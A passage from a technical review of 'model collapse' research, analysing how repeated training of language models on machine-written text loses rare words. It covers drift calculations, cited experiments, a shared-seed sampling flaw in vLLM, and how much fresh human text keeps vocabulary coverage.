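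Vocabulary coverage does not explain Kang's ranking, since plain web text had the widest coverage of any training collection. The charts behind that finding give no coverage percentages. They also count subword tokens, from a list of about 128,000, rather than whole words, so they could miss the loss of many words whose pieces remain common.

### Fine-tuning on mixtures

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, looked for a safe share of synthetic examples in fine-tuning data. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters to generate new examples for five tasks, then replaced up to half of the original training examples with the generated ones. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 24.1% with no synthetic examples, 22.8% at a share of 20%, 19.3% at 30% and 14.2% at 50%. Its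 reading comprehension score fell proportionally much less, from 68.2 to 60.3 at a share of 50%.

They conclude that shares up to 20% are safe and that larger models tolerate more. At a share of 30%, the smallest model lost 38% of its mathematics score and the largest lost 16%, but the largest lost more in percentage points, 4.5 against the smallest model's 3.1. Kang and colleagues found the reverse in pre-training, where larger models handled a high share of rephrased text slightly less well.

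The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the accuracy of the 6.9-billion-parameter model after one round at a 30% share as 19.3% in one place and 23.8% in another. The safe share for the largest model is about 16% by the paper's formula but 27% in its text. The evidence for the 20% threshold is therefore weak.

These results also have little to do with vocabulary. A model that solves a quarter of its mathematics problems will probably write many wrong solutions, and Du and colleagues chose not to filter them out. Fine-tuning on wrong solutions could lower accuracy even if no word became rarer.

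### How a narrower vocabulary can go with better prediction

A low perplexity can simply mean that the text is easy to predict. As Zhu and colleagues raised the machine-written share, GPT-2's training loss fell but its perplexity on human text rose. *Open CDLM* reports a similar case with two diffusion language models, RePlaid and LangFlow. Measured with another model, RePlaid's text had a much lower perplexity than LangFlow's (17.09 against 36.16), but in samples of 705,115 words it had fewer distinct words (37,384 against 41,763).

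Kang's result needs a different explanation, because those models did predict human text better. One reason is that rare words carry little weight in an average. The mix with one-third Wikipedia-style text lowered the loss by 0.27 nats per token compared with web text alone. If rare words made up 5% of the test text, their loss would have to rise by more than 5 nats on average to cancel that gain, which means the model would give them only about one two-hundredth of their former probability. Kang and colleagues do not report the loss on rare words separately for each mix, so the models could have become somewhat worse at predicting rare words without the averages showing it.

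Another reason is that rephrasing can correct the frequencies of very common tokens. In the web text, the token for a full stop followed by a blank line was much rarer than in the test texts, and the model trained on web text alone predicted it badly. Because this token ends so many paragraphs, predicting it better can outweigh many small losses on unusual words.

The wider vocabulary of raw web text may also be less useful than its size suggests. Some of the extra items are words that people need, such as the Danish "hvor", which caused high losses where it was missing. Others are likely to be misspellings, product codes and fragments of menus, and a model can predict ordinary prose just as well without them.

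Replacing one-third of a 100-billion-token human corpus with machine text eliminates few distinct words. A word that people use once in 100 million tokens would occur about 1,000 times in the original corpus, and about 670 of those occurrences would remain on average even if the machine text never used it. The model would still have plenty of examples to learn from. But a later model that has to learn from this model's output would start with fewer examples of any word this one under-uses.

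## What happens when models train on their own output for several generations

When each model in a lineage trains only on the previous model's output, the words that one model omits are missing from the next model's training text. Random sampling removes some rare words in every generation, and a word that the models under-use gets rarer each time. Neural lineages don't always follow the simple pattern of the word trigram models, because most start from a model already trained on English text and researchers choose different settings for generating the text.

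### One turn of the loop

In each generation, the current model writes a corpus, either without a prompt or by continuing prompts. The researcher may select part of this text, for example by discarding malformed passages, before training the next model on it.

Experiments differ in how much human influence they let in. Le had OPT-125m write from a blank start, so no human words came in through prompts. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, gave their models 256 tokens of a Wikipedia article and had them write the next 256. Most researchers also fine-tune a fresh copy of the original pretrained model in each generation, so only text passes from one generation to the next. Others start with the previous model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and train it further.

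A small bias can do a lot of damage when it repeats. Suppose every model uses a certain word only a fraction $b$ as often as its training corpus does. A word with $c$ occurrences then has an expected count of $c\,b^t$ after $t$ generations, and the recursion for random loss becomes

$$q(t+1)=e^{\,b\,(q(t)-1)},$$

where $q(t)$ is again the chance that a single occurrence has no descendants left after $t$ generations. These are the results after ten generations:

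| Use relative to the corpus, $b$ | Expected count of a word that started with 10 | Chance that it is gone | Chance that a word that started with 50 is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (drift only) | 10 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 41% | 1.2% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 68% | 15% |

Common words can also disappear quickly if each model under-uses them. Under drift alone, a word with 1,000 occurrences has an even chance of lasting about 2,900 generations. If each model uses the word 10% less often than it appears in the training text, its expected count falls to one after 66 generations. This assumes a constant bias, which is a simplification because a restarted model returns partway to its original probabilities each time.

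### An early measurement on three writing tasks

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured several kinds of linguistic variety over six generations of OPT-350M, a larger version of OPT-125m. The first model trained on human-written examples. Each later model was a fresh copy of OPT-350M trained on the previous model's answers to the same prompts. The three tasks were summarising news articles, completing abstracts of computational linguistics papers from the title and first sentence, and writing stories from a short prompt.

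| Task | Writer | Type-token ratio | Distinct three-word sequences | Variety of sentence structure | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | People | 7.36 | 81.1 | 3.17 | 46.6 |
| | First model | 5.99 | 68.5 | 1.65 | 47.2 |
| | Sixth model | 3.66 | 49.2 | 0.82 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts | People | 3.09 | 75.0 | 4.52 | 40.4 |
| | First model | 2.06 | 48.3 | 3.80 | 39.4 |
| | Sixth model | 1.69 | 29.5 | 4.10 | 37.1 |
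| Stories | People | 2.23 | 70.6 | 4.84 | 43.7 |
| | First model | 0.84 | 44.2 | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| | Sixth model | 0.61 | 38.6 | 1.96 | 42.5 |

All the scores are percentages. Guo and colleagues cut the texts to a fixed length, so the type-token ratios within a task also show relative vocabulary size. By that measure, the sixth story model used 27% as many different words as people did. Variety of meaning hardly changed in any task.

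Most of the vocabulary loss in stories appeared in the first model, which was trained on human stories but used 62% fewer different words than people. Between the first and sixth models, the type-token ratio fell by 27% for stories and 39% for news summaries, and distinct three-word sequences fell most for abstracts. Only variety in sentence structure fell fastest for stories, although Guo and colleagues describe the later decline as fastest for stories overall.

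The tasks also used different sampling settings. The story models used a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7, while the news models used a top-p of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.3, which almost always leaves only the most probable token. The differences between tasks may therefore come from the settings as much as from the kind of writing.

A common pattern can come to dominate the text, as it did in the abstracts. Human authors often include a sentence linking to their code or data. After a few generations, the models wrote one such sentence after another, each with a different web address.

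### Restarting a model and inheriting its weights

Le counted rare words directly in the neural runs. The worst loss was in a small character-level model trained from scratch in every generation on 60,000 characters of text, starting with Darwin's. After six generations of training only on its own output, its corpus had 4% of the rare-word coverage of generation 0. In the curve Le fitted to the results, 83% of rare words disappear almost completely at the first copy, and the rest decline by about 20% per generation. This is consistent with a model that cannot spell most rare words but copies a few fairly well.

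OPT-125m, which trained on 4,000 passages of 64 tokens in each generation, did much better. After ten generations, 59% of the vocabulary was left, compared with the 33% that drift alone predicts. Its predictions still got worse, with perplexity on human text rising from 47 to 102.

Le's explanation is that the original weights keep resupplying lost words, which can work even if fine-tuning leaves those weights little influence. Suppose a fine-tuned model takes 90% of its word probabilities from the latest corpus and 10% from the original OPT. If the original would write a word three times on average in a corpus of that length, the word still has an expected count of 0.3 after it vanishes, so it has a 26% chance of returning in each generation. Words that people use more often return sooner, which would not happen with smoothing that spreads probability evenly over a word list.

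Le tested this with the lineages that trained on computer science abstracts and 30% fresh text. The restarted models had an excess loss of 0.48 nats on rare words, against 0.21 on frequent ones. The models with inherited weights had an excess loss of 0.83 nats on rare words, so they gave these words only about 44% of the probability that the fresh-text models gave them. The loss was still growing by 0.07 nats per generation in the inherited lineages but had levelled off in the restarted ones.

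This supports Le's explanation only indirectly, because the test measured probabilities in lineages that received fresh text, while the 59% figure refers to surviving words in a lineage that received none. Repeating the original run with inherited weights would be a more direct test.

Restarting can restore only what the pretrained model knew. In another experiment, Le invented 2,000 people and trained OPT on sentences about where they lived. When nobody moved and 30% of the text was fresh, inherited models named the right city for 65% of the people and restarted models for 19%. The original OPT knew nothing about these people, so each restart discarded what earlier generations had learned. Restarts should likewise fail to protect words coined after a model's pretraining.

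### How the sampling method changes the outcome

The effect of lowering the temperature compounds from one generation to the next. If each model learned its training text perfectly, ten rounds of generation at a temperature of 0.9 would match a single round at $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. A word that started out 100 times less likely than another would end up about half a million times less likely.

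The effect of truncated sampling does not necessarily compound this way. Under the same assumption of perfect learning, top-k removes no more tokens after the first round, because the same $k$ tokens stay on top. Top-p can remove more tokens in later rounds, but it stops once all the remaining tokens are needed to reach the threshold. In the earlier example of a boat lost in the storm, a top-p of 0.9 removes "tempest" and "maelstrom" in the first round and "squall" in the second, then keeps "storm", "fog" and "gale" in every later round.

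Drayson and colleagues compared six sampling methods over generations 0 to 9, restarting GPT-2 and SmolLM2, a newer small model, each generation. Their diversity score multiplies the shares of a document's two-, three- and four-word sequences that are distinct, so a high score means little repetition. The formula in their paper subtracts each share from 1, but the scores make sense only without that step. Human text scored 88.8.

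| Sampling method | GPT-2, generation 0 | GPT-2, generation 9 | SmolLM2, generation 0 | SmolLM2, generation 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered probabilities | 94.9 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 91.6 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 87.8 | 25.1 | 83.0 | 24.4 |
| Top-k, 50 tokens | 84.6 | 70.2 | 82.6 | 57.4 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 92.3 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 47.4 |
| Beam search | 16.8 | 10.9 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| Always the most probable token | 1.0 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

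Lowering the temperature slightly, from 1 to 0.9, made both models highly repetitive by generation 9. Beam search, which looks for a highly probable sequence instead of drawing at random, produced repetitive text from the start. In Srivastava's GPT-2 runs, variety also grew at higher temperatures and shrank at lower ones, although the temperature at which this switch happened depended on the measure.

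GPT-2 scored very high with unaltered probabilities, but its text was poor. The text's similarity to human writing fell from 90.2 to 7.2, on a scale where human text scores 100, and the model's perplexity on human text rose from 29 to 59. At a temperature of 0.9, perplexity rose only to 45, although the text was far more repetitive. SmolLM2 deteriorated much less with unaltered probabilities: its similarity score fell from 91.3 to 83.8, and its perplexity rose from 13.4 to 14.8. The same method can therefore work well for one model and produce incoherent text with another. All these scores measure repetition or prediction, so they don't show how many of the words in human text the models still used.

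### Words that multiply and words that decline

Repeated self-training can also change which kinds of words and constructions a model favors. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, trained five models on their own output for ten rounds, starting each round from the previous round's weights. In GPT-2's text, connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" became 126% more frequent, and hedges such as "perhaps" became 44% more frequent. Question marks fell by 92% and passive constructions by 56%. GPT-2 showed no comparable pattern when it trained on new human text in every round instead.

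The type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, rose from 89.2% to 98.0% over 100-word windows. A ratio of 98.0% is implausibly high for ordinary English, in which "the" alone usually occurs several times in 100 words. Liu generated the text with a repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once they have appeared, and training on that text probably taught the models to repeat words even less. The higher ratio is therefore not evidence of a larger vocabulary.

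Liu argues that features needing more complex grammar decline faster, and that complexity predicts the decline better than frequency does. The link between complexity and decline was too weak to rule out chance in GPT-2, but stronger in the other four models. Individual features varied a great deal, however. Exclamation marks need no complex grammar but fell by 99% in GPT-2, while question marks rose by 44% in Pythia-1.4B. All the prompts were the beginnings of statements, which may have pushed the text toward essays.

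Even if Liu is right about grammar, frequency can still matter for rare words, because the features in the test were all fairly common. Subjunctives, among the rarest, occurred about 0.24 times per 1,000 tokens in a separate sample from GPT-2, which would be about 180 times in each training corpus. Sampling drift would almost never eliminate a feature that common in ten generations. Liu's results therefore reflect the models' biases, which can change the frequency of common features long before drift could remove them.

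In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found a clearer effect of frequency in two larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They restarted the models for each of ten generations and tracked 50 grammatical constructions in LLaMA-2's text. The rarest quarter of the constructions kept 32% of its original entropy, a measure of how varied its use was, while the most common quarter kept 88%.

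Irregular English verb forms declined by 43%, again starting with the rare ones. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but "went" was still in use at the tenth. Liu's GPT-2 lineage also shifted from irregular to regular past tenses, although one of the Pythia models did not. When "wringed" replaces "wrung", the number of types stays the same but coverage of human vocabulary falls, because people don't normally write "wringed".

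*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* also reports that the exponent in Zipf's law fell from 1.07 to 0.82 and treats this as a narrowing of the vocabulary. But a lower exponent means that word frequencies are more even. This could happen because the most common words are used less often, as in one of Srivastava's lineages, so the drop is weak evidence that rare words disappeared.

### Losses caused by repeated random numbers

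Some of the fastest losses in neural lineages come from a mistake in how researchers generate the text. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced it to how researchers use vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Software generates random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

To choose the next token, vLLM draws a random number $x$ for every token on the model's list, from an exponential distribution with mean 1. It divides each token's probability by the token's random number and writes the token with the largest result. Over many independent draws, every token comes up exactly as often as its probability says. But for any particular draw $x$, a token with probability $p$ wins with probability

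$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x(1-p)}{p}\right),$$

averaged over what the other tokens might draw.

Suppose a token has a probability of 2% and its random number is $x=0.01$. Its chance of being chosen is then 61%. If the random numbers are drawn independently for each text, this low value affects only one text. But when a researcher gives vLLM a single seed for a whole batch of prompts, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at the same step, so the token can appear at the same place in many unrelated texts. Training on these texts might raise its probability to 10%. If the next generation uses the same seed, the token's chance of being chosen at that step rises to 91%.

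Liu and Han tested this with models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, restarting them in each generation. They measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique across 800 texts, and compared four ways of setting the seed in two StableLM models:

| Same seed for all prompts? | Same seeds in every generation? | StableLM-2-1.6B, generations 0 → 3 | StableLM-3B, generations 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
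| Yes | Yes | 0.98 → 0.15 | 0.98 → 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| No | Yes | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| No | No | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Only the combination of a shared seed and its reuse caused the rapid loss. By generation 3, a single phrase appeared in nearly every text from these two models. Five other models also became repetitive under this combination, but not when each prompt had its own seed.

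Part of the damage was permanent. When Liu and Han gave each prompt its own seed at generation 3 of the damaged StableLM-2-1.6B lineage, the unique share recovered to 0.82, but the favoured phrase still appeared in 46% of the texts. Changing a shared seed between generations did not fully solve the problem either. In the StableLM-3B lineage, the phrase "British Army Chief General" appeared in generation 4 and reached 15% of the texts by generation 8.

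The same seeding pattern occurs in published work. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared ways of combining real and synthetic data over several generations. Their code sends vLLM 64 identical empty prompts at a time with one seeded configuration, and asks for 64 texts from each. Liu and Han ran the same kind of request and got only 64 different texts, each appearing 64 times. In one released set of texts from Gemma-2-27B, three-quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times.

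Copying on this scale would also reduce vocabulary coverage. A word expected to appear ten times in a normal corpus has only a 0.005% chance of being absent. If every text is one of 64 copies, a corpus of the same length has a sixty-fourth as much independent text, and the chance rises to about 86%.

### Which results are still reliable

Any rapid rise in repetition is now suspect if the researchers used vLLM with one seed for a whole batch and reused that seed in later generations. The Gemma-2-27B results in *Collapse or Thrive* need rechecking for this reason. Liu and Han did not test whether the duplicated texts changed that paper's conclusions, or check which other published studies of collapse used repeated seeds.

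The fault does not affect the drift calculations or the trigram lineages that matched them. It also cannot explain the repetition that Drayson and colleagues found with beam search, which makes no random draws. It is a poor explanation for their other results too. Both of their models became repetitive at a temperature of 0.9 but not at 1, whereas in the StableLM models, repeated seeds caused the rapid loss at 1 but not at 0.7. Le's OPT lineage kept more rare words than drift predicts, while shared draws would tend to remove rare words.

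Separate seeds did not stop all deterioration. Five of Liu and Han's eight models still changed slowly, with perplexity increases over three generations ranging from a third to about a doubling. The other three became incoherent. By generation 3, one of them, Granite-3.3-2B, produced long runs of symbols in 93% of its texts, although nearly all its four-word sequences were still unique.

The share of unique sequences can stay near 1 even as a model's vocabulary shrinks, because common words can still form new combinations. Three generations of drift would eliminate about 63% of the words that occur only once in a corpus, but this share could stay almost unchanged.

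Liu and Han's comparison of inherited and restarted weights has the same limitation. For StableLM-2-1.6B with separate seeds, the two methods gave similar repetition scores and perplexity. Neither measure separates out the probabilities of rare words, where Le found larger losses with inherited weights.

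## How much human text keeps rare words in the corpus

When each generation of a model trains only on the previous generation's output, words keep disappearing because little or nothing restores them. Including some newly sampled human writing in every generation's corpus does restore them. Rare-word coverage still falls at first, but then levels off at a point that depends mainly on the amount of new human writing.

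### Where the loss stops

Le describes the process with a short recursion. Let $q(t)$ now stand for the rare-word coverage of generation $t$'s corpus relative to generation 0. The next corpus contains a rare word if the fresh text supplies it, which has probability $\phi$. If the fresh text lacks the word, the machine-written part can still contain it, provided that the previous corpus had the word and copying preserved it. The probability that copying preserves a word is $\sigma$, so

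$$q(t+1)=\phi+(1-\phi)\,\sigma\,q(t).$$

Coverage stops changing when $q(t+1)$ and $q(t)$ have the same value, $q^*$. Putting $q^*$ on both sides gives $q^*-(1-\phi)\sigma q^*=\phi$, and therefore

$$q^*=\frac{\phi}{1-(1-\phi)\,\sigma}.$$

Suppose fresh text supplies 40% of the rare words and copying preserves 80%. The plateau is then $0.4/(1-0.6\times0.8)$, or 77%. Starting from 100%, coverage falls to 88%, 82% and 79% in the first three generations, because the distance to the plateau roughly halves each time. A lineage that had fallen to 20% would climb toward the same plateau, reaching 50%, 64% and 71% in the next three generations.

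If there is no fresh text, $\phi$ is 0 and so is the plateau. If copying preserves nothing, the plateau is just $\phi$. Le's small character-level model, which misspells most rare words, is close to the second case. Its coverage settled at about 41% with 30% fresh text, compared with 4% with none.

### Why 10% fresh text supplies more than 10% of the rare words

A text's vocabulary grows more slowly than its length (Heaps' law), so a tenth of the text contains more than a tenth of its vocabulary.

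Le's trigram corpora had 30,000 tokens. A word that people use once in 30,000 tokens has a 63% chance of appearing in an all-human corpus of that size and a 9.5% chance of appearing in 3,000 fresh tokens, which is 15% of the all-human chance. That ratio rises to 41% with 9,000 fresh tokens and 62% with 15,000. On Darwin, Le found that fresh text alone supplied 15%, 40% and 60% of the rare words at these three sizes. The close match is partly luck, since the real vocabulary includes both rarer and more common words.

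An earlier version of Le's paper assumed that 10% fresh text supplies 10% of the rare words. It also underestimated how many words copying preserves, and its plateaus were nearly right only because these two errors mostly offset each other.

### Coverage with 10%, 30% and 50% fresh text

In the trigram runs, Le drew new sentences from the original book for every generation. Le trained OPT-125m on Wikipedia text, restarting from the model's original weights each generation. The table shows rare-word coverage relative to generation 0, after twelve generations for the trigram models and ten for OPT-125m.

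| Fresh text | Trigrams, Darwin | Trigrams, Melville | OPT-125m | Rise in trigram perplexity, Darwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 18% | 59% | 7.7-fold |
| 10% | 49% | 47% | 69% | 2.8-fold |
| 30% | 75% | 73% | 81% | 1.6-fold |
| 50% | 86% | 87% | 89% | 1.3-fold |

In the trigram models, increasing the share of fresh text from zero to 10% raises coverage on Darwin by 29 percentage points, while increasing it from 30% to 50% adds only 11. A drift model that includes fresh text and has no fitted parameters predicts all these trigram figures to within one point.

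OPT-125m gains less from the first 10%, probably because its original weights already restore some lost words. Its perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102 without fresh text, but levelled off at 68, 56 and 52 with the three shares of fresh text.

The drift simulation predicts better than the recursion with a fixed $\sigma$. The plateaus on Darwin imply a $\sigma$ of about 0.82 with 10% fresh text but 0.76 with 50%. More fresh text leaves less room for machine-written text, so copying preserves fewer words. Fresh text also changes how many copies of each word the corpus holds, so, as Le points out, fixed rates fitted to one mixture are wrong for the others.

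### What fresh text does for a single word

At 49% coverage, about half of the rare words are present at any time, but which ones are present changes as words drop out and come back. A word's chance of being present depends on how common it is in human writing.

The drift calculation extends to this case. If a share $f$ of each corpus is fresh, one occurrence of a word leads on average to $1-f$ occurrences in the next machine-written part. Let $s_k$ be the chance that it still has descendants after $k$ generations. Then $s_0=1$ and

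$$s_{k+1}=1-e^{-(1-f)\,s_k}.$$

Now take a word that would occur $\lambda$ times on average in an all-human corpus of the same size. Each generation's fresh text brings in $f\lambda$ new occurrences on average. The word is absent only if the lines from all these occurrences, in every past generation, have ended. In a long-running lineage, the chance of that is

$$\exp\!\Big(-f\lambda\sum_{k\ge0}s_k\Big).$$

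| Expected occurrences in an all-human corpus | Absent from an all-human corpus | Absent with 50% fresh | Absent with 30% fresh | Absent with 10% fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 42% | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 2% |

Even 10% fresh human text is usually enough to keep a word in the corpus if the word is expected to occur ten times. No share of fresh text can do much to preserve a word expected to occur only once, because an all-human corpus of the same length would often lack it too.

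These figures assume that models use each word as often as their training text does. If they use it only a fraction $b$ as often, its expected count settles at

$$\frac{f\lambda}{1-(1-f)\,b}.$$

With $b=0.8$, the word ends up at 36% of its human frequency when 10% of the text is fresh, 68% when 30% is fresh, and 83% when 50% is fresh. Without fresh text, its frequency would fall toward zero, so fresh text also keeps a model's bias from compounding without limit.

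### When the human text keeps changing

So far, the human text has come from a fixed source. But people also start using new words, and a model cannot copy a word that was never in its training corpus.

Le tested this by joining Darwin's and Melville's books and drawing fresh text from a window of 3,000 sentences that moved forward each generation. At the fastest setting, the window held entirely new sentences each generation, and 56% of its rare words had been absent from the previous window. Le compared each lineage's coverage with that of a corpus drawn entirely from the current window.

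With 30% fresh text, coverage was 81% when the window stayed fixed and 70% when it changed completely every generation. With 10% fresh text, coverage was 54% and 46%, respectively. Reaching 80% coverage required about 30% fresh text with the fixed window and about 45% with the changing one. This increase is modest for such a rapid change, partly because 44% of the rare words in each new window had also been in the previous one, so machine-written text could still supply some of them.

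A changing text window made little difference to OPT-125m. With 30% fresh text, its coverage of the current Wikipedia window was 70% whether the window stayed the same or changed completely. On abstracts written after OPT's original training, a changing window raised the excess loss on rare words by only 0.04 nats in restarted models. Le attributes this to new text adding words without making the old ones wrong. Facts, however, can become wrong, and when Le's invented people moved to new cities, models kept naming the old ones.

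### The number of human words and their share

If a developer keeps the amount of fresh text fixed while adding machine-written text, the fresh share falls, but the supply of rare words stays the same.

Gilestro argues that preserving variety depends on the number of real samples per generation, not their share. In the genetic version of the drift model, with $m$ real samples per generation and a much larger number of copied ones, diversity settles at about $2m/(2m+1)$ of its original value. One real sample keeps two-thirds and ten keep 95%, however large the copied part is. But diversity here means the chance that two draws differ, which rare words barely affect. Keeping rare words takes far more fresh text. If people use a word once in a million tokens, it has a 63% chance of appearing in a generation with a million fresh tokens, and a 95% chance with three million.

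The single-word calculation supports this up to a point. Suppose the fresh text in each generation contains a word once on average. If fresh text is half the corpus, the word is absent about 18% of the time. If the developer adds machine-written text until the fresh share is 10%, the word is absent only 2% of the time, because the larger corpus holds more copies from earlier generations. The number of human tokens therefore matters most for keeping a word in the corpus at all. The share still affects how common the word is, because a model that under-uses it has more influence when more of the corpus is machine-written.

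The fresh text also has to cover the subjects whose rare words need preserving. Gilestro simulated 1,000 items in ten topics and compared two ways of allocating the same number of real samples. Focusing the samples on one topic kept about half of its rare items, while spreading them over all ten kept 7%. By the same logic, fresh news articles would do little to preserve rare botanical words.

Kazdan and colleagues compared the effects of the number and share of real examples, but they measured average loss rather than results for individual words. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on many mixes of synthetic examples and examples from HelpSteer2, an instruction dataset that they treated as real data. Taken alone, the number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and their share explained 34%. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding a small amount of synthetic data lowered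 the loss. With more than that, adding synthetic data almost always raised it. If the synthetic examples came from the faulty seeding that Liu and Han found in the project's code, many were copies of one another, which could exaggerate the harm.

### Keeping all the earlier text

Accumulation gave Le's corpus 100% coverage because it keeps the original text, but a word's share of the corpus can still fall. Take a word that occurs once in the original text and suppose that each generation adds a block of the same length. The first new block is expected to contain the word once. If it doesn't, the word's share has halved, so the second block is expected to contain it only half a time, and so on. The chance that all twelve new blocks lack the word is

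$$e^{-(1+1/2+1/3+\cdots+1/12)}\approx4.5\%.$$

The word's share is then a thirteenth of what it was, and a model that learned this share would have a loss about 2.6 nats higher on that word. Other words become more common by chance, so the average share stays the same. But perplexity depends on logarithms, so when a word loses share, the loss rises by more than it falls when an equally common word gains the same amount.

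Dilution of rare words can explain only part of the 1.3-fold rise in perplexity on Darwin, which equals an extra 0.26 nats per token. In the imaginary book that follows Zipf's law, words that occur once make up about 5% of the text. Even if every one of them fell to a thirteenth of its share, the average loss would rise by only about 0.13 nats.

Word order probably causes much of the rest. Le's trigram model draws one word in ten from overall word frequencies, ignoring context, so its text contains many sequences that no person would write. By generation 12, such text makes up twelve-thirteenths of the corpus. Human phrases remain, but they compete with many odd continuations of the same opening words. The lineage with 50% fresh text had the same 1.3-fold rise with 86% coverage, so perfect coverage of the corpus did not make the model better at predicting human text.

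Accumulation also slows the damage from a constant bias. If the corpus has $k$ equal blocks and the next block uses a word $b$ times as often as the corpus does, the word's share is multiplied by $(k+b)/(k+1)$, which gets closer to 1 as $k$ grows. With $b=0.9$, the word keeps 80% of its original share after twelve generations and 66% after a hundred. Under replacement, it would keep 28% after twelve generations and almost nothing after a hundred.

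### The dispute over how much real data is enough

Researchers disagree about whether accumulation solves the problem, mostly because they measure different things.

The case for accumulation is based on average loss. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of children's stories. Test loss rose from generation to generation when new machine text replaced the old text, but stayed level or fell when the new text was added to the old. The larger corpus explained only part of the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the old text was replaced with an equally large amount of new machine text. The researchers also proved that the error of a simple linear model stays bounded under accumulation.

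TinyStories is a weak test of rare words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it at a kindergarten reading level, so even the "real" data were machine-written and used a small vocabulary. An image experiment in the same paper is more relevant. It trained a model to generate faces on accumulated data, which kept all the original photographs. The model still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. Keeping rare items in a corpus therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce them.

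Training on all the accumulated text also takes more compute each generation. Kazdan and colleagues therefore let data accumulate but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. Loss rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. Sampling makes accumulation less effective at preserving rare words. Suppose a word occurs ten times in the original text, the machine-written blocks never use it, and each sample is as long as the original text. By generation 12, the sample contains the word 0.8 times on average, so there is a 46% chance that the next model trains on a sample without it.

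Old human text also cannot supply words that it never contained. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analysed a model that learns next-token probabilities by counting. They proved that reusing the first corpus provides no new information about human language, however long the lineage runs. With a fresh share $\alpha$ and large corpora of constant size, the squared error in the probabilities settles at about

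$$\frac{1}{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$$

times that of the first model. This is 5.3 times with 10% fresh text, 2.0 times with 30% and 1.3 times with 50%. If the corpora keep growing and the fresh share stays constant, the error falls towards zero. Squared error mostly reflects common tokens, but the distinction between old and fresh text matters even more for rare words, since each new sample of human writing contains some that all the earlier samples lacked.

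Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Like Li and Zou, they found that in linear regression a constant synthetic share leaves an error proportional to the square of that share, however much data there is. Reweighting the two sources helps only if the synthetic data gets almost no weight. They write that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough for collapse, though *Context Collapse* (2026) gives their figure as 0.1%. Neither figure is a threshold, because any constant synthetic share leaves some error. At a share of 1%, the remaining error is one ten-thousandth of what purely synthetic data would leave, so "collapse" here means that improvement eventually stops, possibly at a very low error.

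Bakshi and Chakraborty's more hopeful result does not contradict this. Their synthetic text comes from the latest model, which improves as the corpora grow, while the regression has a fixed mismatch between real and synthetic data. Which case fits a rare word depends on why models write it less often. More text can close the gap if the cause is too little data, but not if it is a sampling filter. Even then, a larger corpus contains more examples of the word, so the regression result implies a lasting error in the word's frequency, not its disappearance.

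Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on mixes of simple stories and synthetic versions of them. Synthetic text slowed the models' progress. The researchers expected progress to level off eventually, but the experiment did not reach that point.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differing definitions of collapse. In one study, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. Le's lineage with 10% fresh text is similarly ambiguous. Its perplexity is stable, but it has lost about half its rare-word coverage, so it has collapsed under a definition based on the loss of rare data but not under one based on endless growth in error.

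The reassuring results about accumulation therefore do not show what happens to rare words. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare data to disappear, but they do not know how much or how fast. As far as they knew, nobody had worked out how accumulation affects measures other than average loss.

*Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) warns that the loss threatens communities whose languages have little written text, and that reintroducing enough language becomes harder as the loss progresses. In Le's recursion, by contrast, fresh text works as well when added late as when added early, and a lineage at 20% coverage recovers within a few generations. But the recursion assumes that fresh text remains available. If people stop writing a word, or if developers mistake machine-written text for human text, $\phi$ falls, which lowers the plateau.

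## Filters and generation methods that lose or keep rare words

Few developers train on raw model output. They usually generate more text than they need and keep what scores best on some measure of quality. Many of these scores are higher for more probable text, which tends to have fewer rare words, so a filter meant to improve a corpus can shrink its vocabulary faster than random sampling does. Other proposed remedies change how much a model learns from each token, recover human text from a mixed corpus, or add words from another source.

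### Why likelihood filters remove rare words

A likelihood filter scores each passage by its average loss, the mean of $-\ln p$ over its tokens, and keeps the passages with the lowest scores. Suppose an ordinary token has a loss of 3.5 nats and a rare word has a loss of 10. In a passage of 64 tokens, one rare word raises the average by 6.5/64, or about 0.1 nats. If the averages otherwise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, a passage with the rare word has a 37% chance of being in the lower-loss half, against 50% for other passages.

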